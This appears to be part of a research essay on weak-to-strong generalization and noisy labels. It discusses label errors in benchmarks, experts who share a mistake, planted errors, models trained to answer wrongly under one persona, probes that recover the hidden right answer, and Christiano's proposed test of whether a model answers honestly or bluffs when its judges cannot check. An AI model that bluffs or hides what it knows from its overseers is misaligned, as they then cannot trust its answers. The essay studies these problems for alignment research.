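In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every rating by one step, which barely affected the results. They call this systematic noise, but they chose the direction of each shift at random, so it did not depend on the replies. A one-step shift also never reverses the rater's preference. The result therefore does not show that a reward model would resist errors that systematically favour tidy wrong answers.

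### Getting the concept without outside labels

If a model can reach the same accuracy with no outside labels at all, the noisy labels cannot have been necessary. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method of this kind called *internal coherence maximization*. The version for large datasets works as follows:

1. The pretrained model labels all the examples itself.
2. A program resolves contradictions. For example, the model may have accepted both 41 and 42 as the answer to the same sum.
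3. The program divides the examples into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups, and the copy relabels the group it has not seen.
4. The program resolves any new contradictions, trains the model on the combined labels, and repeats the process for several rounds.

The method favours labels that the model can predict from the other labels. If the model initially labels most answers by whether they are correct but mislabels a few, correctness will still fit most of the labels, and a copy of the model trained on them may label those few correctly.

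According to the theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several others have matched fine-tuning on true labels. The paper adds that the coherence step uses no labels, but the full process is semi-supervised if one includes pretraining. People supplied that supervision in the pretraining text, which is what Burns and colleagues mean by pretraining leakage.

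Labels can be coherent and still record the wrong concept. If the model judges answers by their tidiness, its labels will predict one another well. The program will find some contradictions, because two different tidy answers to the same sum cannot both be right, but it will not catch a widespread misconception that answers every question consistently.

A label-free method is a useful control for the company. If it reaches 88% and training on the reviewers' marks reaches 89%, the marks have added about one point. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, rewarding the model's own most common answer gained 27.1 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards.

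### Clean labels that get in through tuning

Clean labels can help even a model that has no prior knowledge of the concept and never trains on them. The simplest example is using them to decide when to stop training. When a student starts to get worse by fitting its supervisor's errors, its accuracy on the true labels falls, but its agreement with the supervisor may keep rising.

On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping training at the best point according to the true labels raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over stopping according to the supervisor's labels. On chat preferences, the gain was typically about 5 points. If the supervisor scores 80% and the control 95%, a 15-point rise in PGR is worth 2.25 points of accuracy.

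For students much larger than their supervisors, true labels beat the supervisor's labels by 15 points with ordinary training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. This makes sense because the confidence loss already reduces copying, so the stopping point matters less.

Choosing the best score also tends to overstate accuracy, because the highest score is partly luck. Burns and colleagues caution that their best scores may be slightly too high for this reason. Suppose a company saves 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 85%, and tests each on 500 answers. If the measurement errors were independent, the highest score would be about 88% on average. Versions from the same training run make many of the same mistakes, so the real overestimate would be smaller.

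The same risk arises when researchers try many methods and keep the ones that do best. Burns and colleagues disclose that they checked results against true labels many times while developing their methods. To limit this risk, they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks. The median PGR of nearly 0.8 with the confidence loss is for GPT-4 as the student, so it comes from a held-out model. But that median also includes tasks they had used during development, and separate results for the held-out tasks would be stronger evidence.

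In *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), Zhu, Shen and colleagues found that much of the success of methods for learning from noisy labels came from clean validation examples, and that training directly on those examples used them more efficiently. When they did this, the more complicated methods lost most of their advantage, even with only five clean examples per class.

If the company uses the mathematician's marks to tune a model, it should therefore also fine-tune a model directly on those marks. Suppose the first model reaches 89% after tuning with 100 marks. If fine-tuning directly on the same 100 marks also gives 89%, the reviewers' ten thousand marks may have added nothing.

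### A procedure that keeps the cleaner labels out

The company can avoid most of these problems by fixing its choices before anyone sees a score on the mathematician's test marks:

1. Divide the answers into separate training, validation and test sets. Give the model's developers only the reviewers' marks for the first two, and keep the mathematician's test marks from them.
2. Write down which models, prompts and settings to try, how to choose between them, and which scores to report.
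3. Choose the settings and the stopping point using only the reviewers' marks on the validation set.
4. Prepare the controls, including the untrained model with a good prompt, several models trained on random marks, and the clean-trained control. The last of these needs cleaner marks of its own, on answers outside the test set.
5. Open the test set once and score all the models together.

If the company changes the method after seeing the results, it needs a new test set, because the first one has become part of the tuning data.

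Step 3 may produce a worse model, because a model that copies the reviewers' habits can score better on their validation marks. The harm was small for the models that Chong and colleagues trained on crowd workers' tags, but nearly all of those models had presumably learned the crowd's habits, so choosing better among them may not have helped much.

Any loss from step 3 should be counted in the result, because a company without cleaner labels would have the same loss. Researchers can legitimately reduce it by choosing settings on other tasks that have reliable labels, then keeping those settings for the new task. For example, a company that will need to judge research-level proofs could tune its method on school mathematics. The test would then also measure whether good settings carry over from one task to the other.

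### Is elicitation enough?

A company that only wants a model to mark mathematics answers reliably may not care where the model got the concept. If the model knew mathematics before training and the reviewers' marks led it to use that knowledge, the company has what it needs. Burns and colleagues could say the same, since they set out to elicit what a strong model knows.

The model's prior knowledge from pretraining is not a good reason to dismiss the 89%, because it doesn't make the model's verdicts any less accurate. A model with that knowledge could still have learned to predict the reviewers, so it matters that training on their marks brought out the concept of correctness rather than their habits.

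However, the reply means that the company should compare the model with a prompt or a label-free method, not only with the reviewers. If the aim is elicitation, either might do as well as the model without the reviewers' marks, so beating the reviewers is too easy a test. In the invented example, Model A is excellent, but the ten thousand marks the company paid for added only one point.

It also limits how far the result extends. If the company next wanted to detect a new kind of error in a notation that its own staff invented, the model would have read nothing about the notation and would have to learn the concept from the marks. Model A's success on ordinary mathematics gives little reason to expect that it could. Research-level proofs are harder to judge, because the model may have some of the relevant knowledge without having seen experts apply it to such proofs. Burns and colleagues'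 image experiment is encouraging, since its student models had never seen the labels they learned to give, but recognizing everyday objects is very different from checking a proof that no reviewer can follow.

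## How far can the cleaner test labels be trusted?

The company's test relies on the mathematician's marks. Keeping those marks from the developers prevents leaks, but the marks can still be wrong. She may misread some problems, share a misconception with the reviewers, or mark only the answers that are easy to judge. In other tasks, the people who give the cleaner labels may be answering a different question than the noisy labellers did.

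A few mistakes in the cleaner labels hardly affect clean accuracy. If the mathematician misreads 10 of 500 problems, a perfect model scores 98%. The same mistakes affect agreement on label errors much more. Suppose the reviewers mark 25 of the 500 answers wrongly, and the mathematician's 10 mistakes are on other answers. The company sees 35 disagreements and counts them all as reviewer errors. A model that has learned the concept agrees with the reviewers on the 10 answers they marked correctly, so it seems to reproduce 29% of their errors even though it has reproduced none.

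### Errors in standard test sets

Many researchers treat the labels of a published test set as correct instead of collecting their own cleaner labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten such sets. An algorithm flagged labels to which a trained model gave a low probability, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of the flagged examples for the two largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

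By this rule, about half of the flagged labels were errors, which gives an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten sets. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, and about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 therefore had fairly clean test labels, as far as this method could detect.

For ImageNet, the measured label error rate was 5.8%. But experts also found problems with 16% of a sample of images that the algorithm had not flagged. They spent about a minute on each image, while the crowd workers had spent five seconds. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put the true rate closer to 20%. More than half of the problem images in the unflagged sample showed two valid classes, so their labels were incomplete rather than wrong.

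Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but the ranking changed a lot on the 1,428 images for which most workers had agreed on a label different from the original. On those images, NASNet-large, a big network, fell from first to 29th when the researchers switched from the original labels to the corrected ones, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. One explanation is that larger networks are better at learning systematic label errors.

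Part of this reversal may come from how the researchers found the errors. For ImageNet, the algorithm used the predictions of a network called ResNet-50, and the corrected label was the class those predictions suggested. The 1,428 images therefore favour similar networks and ResNet-50 itself, which rose to second place. They also leave out errors that ResNet-50 had learned.

### ImageNet labelled again

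The original ImageNet labels came from searching the web for a class name and asking people whether each image showed that class. Every image got one label, even if it showed several objects. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected new labels that allowed more than one correct answer per image, then compared models' accuracy on the old and new labels. The slope of new-label accuracy against old-label accuracy was 0.86 for the less accurate half of the models and 0.51 for the more accurate half, so recent gains on the old labels carried over only partly to the new ones.

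They also found that models had learned some of the biases in the labelling process. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, and all four are ImageNet classes. A model that picked one of the correct classes at random would match the original label on about 30% of the desktop computer images. Noisy Student, one of the best models at the time, matched it on 71%, so it must have learned which of several correct labels the original process tended to record. This did not make it less accurate, because all of those labels were correct, so a model can learn both the concept and the biases in the labelling.

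Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) were more thorough in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They used trained annotators to label all 50,000 validation images from scratch, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed no ImageNet class. The table compares GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, with EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. The last two rows cover images with only one correct class.

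| Measure | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original labels | 72.5% | 91.3% |
| Accuracy on the new labels | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| New-label accuracy where the original label was right | 80.9% | 96.9% |
| New-label accuracy where the original label was wrong | 46.1% | 35.6% |

EVA-02 is much more accurate than GPT-5.4 except on images whose original label was wrong, which suggests that it learned some of the labelling errors. According to the published figures, its matches on correctly labelled images are too few to account for its 91.3% agreement with the original labels, so it must have given the wrong original label on at least a third of the images where the old and new labels conflict. With 1,000 classes, chance cannot explain this, but some of the wrong labels confuse species that look alike, so EVA-02 may have made some of the same mistakes as the labellers simply because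 those species are hard to tell apart.

The new labels may also be biased towards GPT-5.4. The annotators could see suggestions from other models while they worked, and in a later round of checking these came from multimodal language models. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have influenced the annotators. Beyer and colleagues had a related problem. They kept the original label without checking it on the roughly 25,000 images where all their models agreed with it, so an error that every model had learned would have remained in their cleaner labels.

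### Looking for errors only where models fail

Benchmarks for language models contain errors too. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain errors. It also notes that wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU to about 96%.

Such errors can change a study's conclusion. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes right answers that had been scored as wrong, in one case because the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors instead of eight. Correcting these cases raised accuracy by four points for one model and three for another. It also made the models look less overconfident, because they had been confident in some of the answers wrongly marked as mistakes.

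Checking every item takes a lot of work, so auditors usually start with the suspicious ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a method that flags items based on the pattern of many models' answers. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a panel of models flagged 363 items in a test of word meanings. Experts then made the final decisions without counting the models' votes, and corrected 211 of the items.

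Checking only the items where a model disagrees with the answer key is an efficient way to find label errors but a poor way to test whether the model has copied them. Every error found this way is one the model did not reproduce, so measured agreement on label errors would be zero for any model, even one that had copied hundreds.

The corrected accuracy would be too high as well. Suppose the key to a 1,000-item test contains 40 errors, and the model gives the right answer on 30 of those items and the key's wrong answer on the other 10. Auditing only the items marked wrong would find the 30 and raise the model's score by 3 points. A full audit would also find the 10 that were wrongly marked correct, so the score would rise by only 2 points.

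Using several models to flag items reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because models share many of their mistakes. AI judges can't be relied on to find the remaining label errors either. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), they missed almost all of the errors that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs.

The number of errors also depends on who confirms them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited 8,552 pairs of chatbot replies labelled with human preferences and flagged 450 as suspicious. One AI judge confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three judges agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. Other language models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors. The human labels may have been wrong, or language models may share preferences that people don't.

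### When the experts share the mistake

Suppose the company replaces the mathematician with a panel of teachers. The reviewers mark 100 of 1,000 answers wrongly. Of these, 40 are wrong answers that look tidy, and 60 are answers to questions about whether 0.999… equals 1. The reviewers believe it doesn't. The teachers mark the 40 tidy answers correctly, but they share the reviewers' belief about 0.999…, so they mark the other 60 wrongly too.

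| Model | True accuracy | Score against the teachers | Agreement on the 40 errors the teachers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the concept | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Has the misconception but ignores tidiness | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Copies every reviewer error | 90% | 96% | 100% |

The model that does the mathematics correctly gets the lowest score. The company could still detect the model that copies every noisy label, because it reproduces all 40 errors that the teachers caught. But the model with only the misconception seems perfect on every measure. The noisy and cleaner labels are identical on the 60 answers about 0.999…, so comparing them cannot reveal the mistake.

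Agreement among the teachers doesn't guarantee that their marks are correct. If all five hold the belief, they will agree on the wrong mark for each of the 60 answers, and their agreement will make those marks look especially reliable.

Shared biases like this occur in practice. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a comparison across 11 languages in which crowd workers consistently rated machine translations more highly than professional translators did. One suggested reason is that people without training in translation miss subtle differences. If so, adding more crowd workers would make the average rating more precise but would not remove the bias.

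Professional training does not guarantee good labels either. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) studied expert ratings of classroom teaching, which were very unreliable. Some models appeared to outperform humans by standard measures, but methods that accounted for the unreliable ratings revealed misleading correlations, as well as racial biases in both the models and the people.

The best protection is a source of cleaner labels whose mistakes have different causes. The teachers' belief about 0.999… would not affect the labels from a computer algebra program. The program might misread some handwriting, but the reviewers would have no reason to misread the same answers.

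### Keeping only the easy answers

Researchers often make test labels more reliable by discarding items on which the labellers disagree. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a collection of exam questions in Urdu, dropped 1,611 of 16,070 questions for this reason. This makes the answer key more defensible, but it also tends to make the test easier.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 TikTok items that crowd workers had judged for hostility to immigrants. The expert agreed with the majority label on 96.3% of the items where the crowd was unanimous, but on only 71.8% of the rest. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 language examples. Model accuracy also fell with human agreement, from about 90% where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least.

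Discarding difficult items from the test set can make a model that only copies its labellers appear more accurate than its training labels. Suppose the reviewers are 98% accurate on 700 straightforward answers and 60% accurate on 300 difficult ones, so 86.6% of their marks are right overall. A panel of experts marks all 1,000 answers, and the company keeps only the 700 on which the panel is unanimous, which are the straightforward ones. A model that copies the reviewers perfectly scores 98% on those, more than 11 points above the overall accuracy of its training labels, without having corrected any of their errors.

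Comparing the noisy and cleaner labels on the same items avoids this problem. On the 700 answers, the reviewers also score 98%, so the apparent gain disappears. The same comparison helps avoid underrating a model. According to *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), filtering a test with a stronger model tends to select examples that people disagree about, so a model may score badly because the test's labels are doubtful.

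Using the same items does not recover the answers the company discarded. The reviewers made 134 errors on the full set, but only 14 are among the 700 answers the company kept. The other 120 would have been the most useful for finding out whether the model copies the reviewers' errors, so the experts should spend longer on the answers they disagree about instead of discarding them.

### When the cleaner label records something else

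A cleaner label may be accurate but record a different property from the noisy one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to share their own social media posts and say which of 27 emotions, if any, each post expressed. Other people and several language models then labelled the same 729 posts. The researchers compared these labels with the writers' own using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the labeller's chosen emotions that matched the writer's with the share of the writer's emotions that the labeller found.

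Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, other readers scored 0.28, and the language models scored 0.40. The models generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did, but still matched the writers poorly.

If a company trained a model on the readers' labels and tested it on the writers' reports, the model would probably do badly. Its poor score would be evidence that it had copied the readers' mistakes only if the labels were meant to record what the writers felt. If the company wants to know how a post will come across to other people, the readers' labels are the right ones, and the writers' reports measure something else.

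The text may also not contain enough information to identify the writer's feelings. A control model trained on the writers' own reports can help test this. If it scores no better than the model trained on readers' labels, those labels are probably not what limits the score.

Rules for combining labels can change the concept too. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* discusses a Reddit comment from a Google dataset, "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five readers each chose a different set of emotions. The dataset's consensus version kept only emotions that at least two people had chosen, which left "approval", an emotion three of the five had not chosen. A model trained on the consensus labels matched them better than 87% of the individual annotators did. Kucharski argues that such a model has at best learned the rule for combining the labels,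 not how to recognize what writers feel.

The difference between majority opinion and expert judgement can be harder to interpret. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. Their median agreement with the experts was 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The workers may have judged badly, or may have rated how kind a message felt while the experts applied a formal definition. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators also ranked translation systems quite differently than crowd workers did.

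Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving the crowd workers the experts' definition and enough time to apply it. If the workers then agreed with the experts, a difference in criteria or effort would explain much of the gap. If they still disagreed, the experts might know something that the definition leaves out.

### When disagreement is information

Even labellers who understand the question in the same way may reasonably disagree. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends this view to experts. It cites earlier arguments that disagreement can reflect real differences in interpretation and that majority voting can erase those differences.

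The data from Nie and colleagues include disagreements of both kinds. In one example, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and labellers had to decide whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the five original labellers said it did, but 93 of the 100 new ones said the description left it open, so the original label was probably the result of a small sample. In another example, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and more labels would not settle whether it follows that the person is "falling to safety", because the new labellers split 50 to 50.

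To check whether such splits were stable, Nie and colleagues collected 100 more labels for some of the examples from a separate group of people. The two groups' distributions of answers were very similar. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the average distance between them was below 0.07, while no model came closer than 0.2 to the human distribution. Most of the disagreement therefore reflected the examples themselves rather than careless labelling.

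But a stable split among reviewers can come from their mistakes rather than from any ambiguity in the mathematics. If 30 of every 100 hurried reviewers pass a certain tidy wrong answer, a new group will probably pass it at a similar rate, and it will still be wrong.

When a concept depends on how people interpret something, disagreement between labellers is information about the concept. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) found no clear answer for 38.5% of 10,668 image-label pairs, even though people had submitted the pairs expecting them to fool a model. The researchers attribute the disagreements to unclear images, differences in the labellers' backgrounds and the way the task was defined. For example, whether a drawing of a bird counts as a bird depends on what the label is for.

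For concepts of this kind, a model that predicts how people in general would answer has learned the concept. But a model may instead have learned the habits of one group of labellers. Researchers can test for this by comparing the model's probabilities with the answers of new labellers from the wider population.

### Two classifiers that change places

Despite these problems, better labels can reveal differences that noisy ones hide. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) trained two classifiers on small photographs. About 40% of both the training and the validation labels were wrong, and the errors depended on the image, so a model could learn some of them. One classifier had first learned from unlabelled images, and the other used co-teaching, in which two networks select probably correct examples for each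 other to train on.

| Classifier | Score on noisy labels | Score on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on unlabelled images | 46.5% | 65.8% |
| Co-teaching | 45.9% | 69.9% |

A developer with only the noisy labels would have chosen the first classifier, although the second was 4.1 points more accurate. Both were more accurate than their training labels, which were about 60% correct.

The relation used for the part-of-speech tags also shows how the classifiers treated the label errors. For the pretrained classifier, the share of errors corrected was about 48 points higher than the share reproduced, so it reproduced at most 26% of them. For co-teaching, the difference was 60 points, so it reproduced at most 20%.

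Bernhardt and colleagues also propose a way to clean labels with less work. Annotators first recheck examples whose labels have a low probability under a model, and leave those with uncertain predictions until later. In simulations, this brought a dataset to 90% correct labels with about a third to two-fifths of the work that random checking needed. The method is useful for cleaning training data, but it would leave many doubtful labels on difficult items, and a test for copying also needs a random sample.

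### How many answers to relabel

The number of cleaner labels needed to compare two models depends on how often exactly one of them is right. Let *d* be the share of items on which this happens, and *Δ* the true difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance test, the number of items is roughly

*n* ≈ 8*d*/*Δ*²

If *d* is 20%, detecting the 4.1-point difference between Bernhardt and colleagues' classifiers takes about 950 items, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 16,000. Detecting their 0.6-point difference on the noisy labels would take more than 40,000, so it is safer to treat the noisy result as a tie, despite the real difference between the classifiers, than as reliable evidence for the worse one.

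On a yes-or-no task, the company can compare two models without marking most of the answers. When the models give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so that answer does not affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on 190 of 950 answers, the mathematician needs to mark only those 190 to compare them. She would still need to mark a random sample of the others to estimate how accurate each model is.

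*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that when individual labels are unreliable and the goal is to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers, it is best to spend the budget on one label each for more items, rather than on several labels per item combined by majority vote. The paper also gives tighter estimates of the required sample size than Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound.

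With a fixed number of labels, labelling more answers once can give stronger evidence of a difference between models than labelling fewer answers three times. If a share *r* of labels are wrong at random, the measured difference shrinks to 1 − 2*r* of its true size. Chance variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of answers, so the strength of the evidence is proportional to (1 − 2*r*)√*n*. If the company can afford 900 labels that are each 80% accurate, labelling 900 answers once gives 0.6 × 30, or 18. Labelling 300 answers three times and taking the majority raises accuracy to 89.6%, but gives only 0.79 × 17.3, or about 13.7.

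The calculation assumes that label errors don't favour either model. If one model has learned the labellers' habits, their errors raise its score. Collecting more labels of the same kind then only makes the company more confident in the wrong ranking.

Repeated labels are also more useful for measuring agreement on label errors, because a mistake by the mathematician can make a reviewer's correct label look like an error. Suppose a student reproduces 50% of the reviewers' errors and the clean-trained control reproduces 30%. If exactly one of the two reproduces the error in 40% of cases, then by the formula, the test needs about 80 label errors. At a noise rate of 5%, the mathematician would have to mark about 1,600 answers to find that many.

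If the first mathematician makes mistakes on 2% of the 1,600 answers, she will disagree with the reviewers on about 112, including roughly 32 that they marked correctly. A second mathematician could recheck all 112 without seeing who gave which mark or the models' outputs, which would add only 7% to the marking. This would remove most of the errors wrongly attributed to the reviewers, but it would miss any mistakes that the first mathematician and the reviewers both made.

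## Which experiments can tell the two explanations apart?

The mathematician had to mark about 1,600 answers to find 80 of the reviewers' errors, and some of those errors would be random slips that a model could not have learned. An experimenter can avoid this wasted work by choosing examples, such as tidy wrong answers, for which they already know both the correct label and the different label that the labelling process would produce.

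If the training data include tidy wrong answers marked "correct", copying the labelling process fits the labels better than learning the concept does, and the experiment tests whether the model learns the concept anyway. If the data contain no tidy wrong answers, both fit the labels equally well, and the experiment tests which one the model learns by default.

### Planting the errors

The surest way to know which labels are wrong is to introduce the errors deliberately. In an appendix to their main study, Burns and colleagues did this with simple science questions. They ran each question through a language model and used the model's internal activations, a long list of numbers, as features. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features, and their accuracy ranged from about 58% to 85%. The student used all the features, so it could reproduce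 any supervisor exactly.

For comparison, they randomly flipped correct labels to match each supervisor's accuracy. The student barely improved on supervisors whose errors it could copy, and it agreed with them much more often than they were right. When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

They also mixed the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of the 300-feature supervisor, which was about 80% accurate. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor, as we would expect if it had filtered out the random errors and kept the ones it could copy. Since the flips made the training labels less accurate than the supervisor, a perfect copy of the supervisor would also have beaten those labels.

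In another experiment, Burns and colleagues kept the number of label errors constant on each of three language tasks and changed which questions had them. They flipped the labels of random questions, the longest or shortest questions, those the clean-trained control was least sure about, or those it most confidently got right. PGR varied widely between these sets of labels. Students learned the errors on long questions much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

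Flipping the labels that the control is most confidently right about rules out shared difficulty as an explanation for a student's mistakes on those questions, because the control answers them all correctly.

In the long-question errors, the labels are the reverse of the truth, so a model has to work out the right answer before it can predict the wrong one. A model can therefore copy a labelling error and still have learned the concept.

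In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked the student what it thought. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. This supports their worry that students will copy more when the labeller is easy to imitate. But repeating a stated verdict is much easier than predicting what a hurried reviewer would say, so the result is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of how much students would copy in practice.

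Prior knowledge does not always prevent a model from learning planted errors. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes training Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of true and false facts. The model had probably learned many of the true ones in pretraining. Its factual accuracy did not improve with the new training, but it gave the planted false answers much more often.

Researchers who cannot plant errors can sort natural ones by kind. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) does this for a model that finds names in text, trained on labels from a larger language model. When the trained model missed a name, the labeller had also made an error at that place 79% of the time. When it found a name but gave it the wrong type, the labeller had made an error there 55% of the time. This suggests that the model picks up omissions from the labeller more readily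 than wrong types. But there was no control model trained on clean labels, so some names may instead be hard for both models to find.

### Models that err for Bob

A model that copies a planted error may have lost the concept, or it may still have the concept but give an answer that doesn't match it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to separate these cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They did this with eight base models on 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

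Bob's errors follow a known rule in each dataset. In addition problems, he accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high. When he judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he checks only whether the second sentence contains a negation word, such as "not".

Mallen and colleagues then fitted *probes*, linear classifiers that take the activations of one layer as input, using only Alice's prompts. In those prompts the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could have learned to detect either. On Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between Bob's and Alice's prompts.

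In a harder test, the probes were fitted to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type of probe had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe fitted to Bob's own labels and 0.87 for one fitted to correct labels in Alice's prompts. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between the other two probes.

The models seem to have represented the right answer even when Bob's rule did not require it. His addition rule requires the correct sum, so finding that sum in the activations is unsurprising. His rule for sentence pairs only requires spotting a negation word, so a model could follow it without working out the right answer. But the best type of probe recovered 86% of the gap on sentence pairs, slightly more than the 81% on addition.

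The models struggled to learn Bob's planted errors on questions about capital cities and authors, so there was little gap to recover and PGR became meaningless. The results also depended on prompt format. With Mistral 7B, average PGR across all the methods fell from 0.63 to 0.41 when the researchers used a variety of formats instead of one.

Quirky models were also trained on correct answers, under Alice's name, to the same kinds of questions that Bob gets wrong. A model trained on the reviewers' marks would lack this advantage, because if reviewers pass every tidy wrong answer, their marks never include a correct verdict on one. So the experiment shows that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, but not that a model trained only on noisy labels will do so.

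Later researchers have reused the design and its central idea. *MechELK* (2026) uses quirky models as a benchmark for a new way of extracting knowledge. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what it knows, instead of fitting a probe from outside. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, but they recovered it both with and without looking at the model's internals. These studies test ways to get hidden knowledge out of a model, so they are less direct evidence about what noisy labels teach.

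### Changing the labeller

A model that has learned the concept should do as well on examples from new annotators as on examples from the annotators it was trained on. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested this on three collections of language questions, using BERT, an early pretrained language model. They held out all the examples from a group of five annotators, trained on everyone else's, and compared the result with that from a random split of the same size.

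On OpenBookQA, a collection of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups tested. On the other two collections, it was lower for about half of the groups, by up to 10 points on common-sense questions and up to 5 on sentence pairs.

A drop could also mean that the new annotators wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific annotator at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the annotator's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on the science and common-sense collections. The added examples should have made little difference if the questions were just hard, so the gain suggests that the model had needed to learn that person's habits. The change was marginal for sentence pairs, so difficulty probably explains most of the variation there.

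The drop does not show that BERT copied anyone's mistakes. These annotators wrote the questions as well as the answers, and a model can use a person's favourite phrases even if every label is correct. Some of the recovery may also have come from subject matter, if an annotator wrote several questions about similar facts.

The company could run a cleaner version because its reviewers only mark answers. It would train a model on the marks of half the reviewers, then have both halves mark the same test answers. It would use the mathematician's marks to find the answers that only one half marked incorrectly. If the model repeated 40% of the first half's errors on these answers and 10% of the second half's, that would be good evidence that it had learned the habits of the reviewers it was trained on.

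If the two figures were equal, the model could still have learned errors that all the reviewers make.

### Judges who cannot check everything

Sometimes nobody can tell the two explanations apart directly, because nobody knows the right answers to the questions that matter. Christiano proposed a stand-in for this situation in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). Researchers would take a model that has learned to predict both English and French text and train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. The judges speak no French. They can check grammar in a textbook and word meanings in a dictionary, but they cannot check whether the writer sounds angry or sad.

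The model must encode some information about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. The experiment tests whether the model will use that information to answer questions about tone when nobody has rewarded it for answering them accurately.

| | Grammar | Word meanings | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | trained | trained | trained |
| Gives plausible answers | trained | trained | trained |
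| Gives accurate answers | trained | trained | tested |

Christiano added the middle row because he doubted that training on accurate answers alone would work. Judges who know no French can still reject an answer that doesn't address the question, such as a dictionary definition when they asked about the writer's mood. They can also penalize answers that contradict each other. After this training, the model should either answer accurately about tone or make up convincing answers. Bilingual speakers, who take no part in training on tone, then check which it does.

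Like the labels in the mathematics example, the judges' approval of answers about tone is noisy, because it rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a right one. Accurate training on the other two subjects might make the model more honest about tone, but the stricter checks could also just make it better at bluffing.

To measure the result, Christiano suggested testing two models on the same subject, one trained on it and one that had to generalize to it. The first is in effect a clean-trained control. He also suggested other ways to divide the questions, such as having judges supervise sentences up to an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13 or 14) and testing the model on college-level sentences.

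He put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%, and thought such a result should make pessimists less pessimistic. If models instead learned to bluff convincingly without becoming honest about tone, he thought this would seriously challenge the most optimistic views of alignment. He would be sceptical of anyone who accepted such a failure but expected future models to succeed just because they were smarter.

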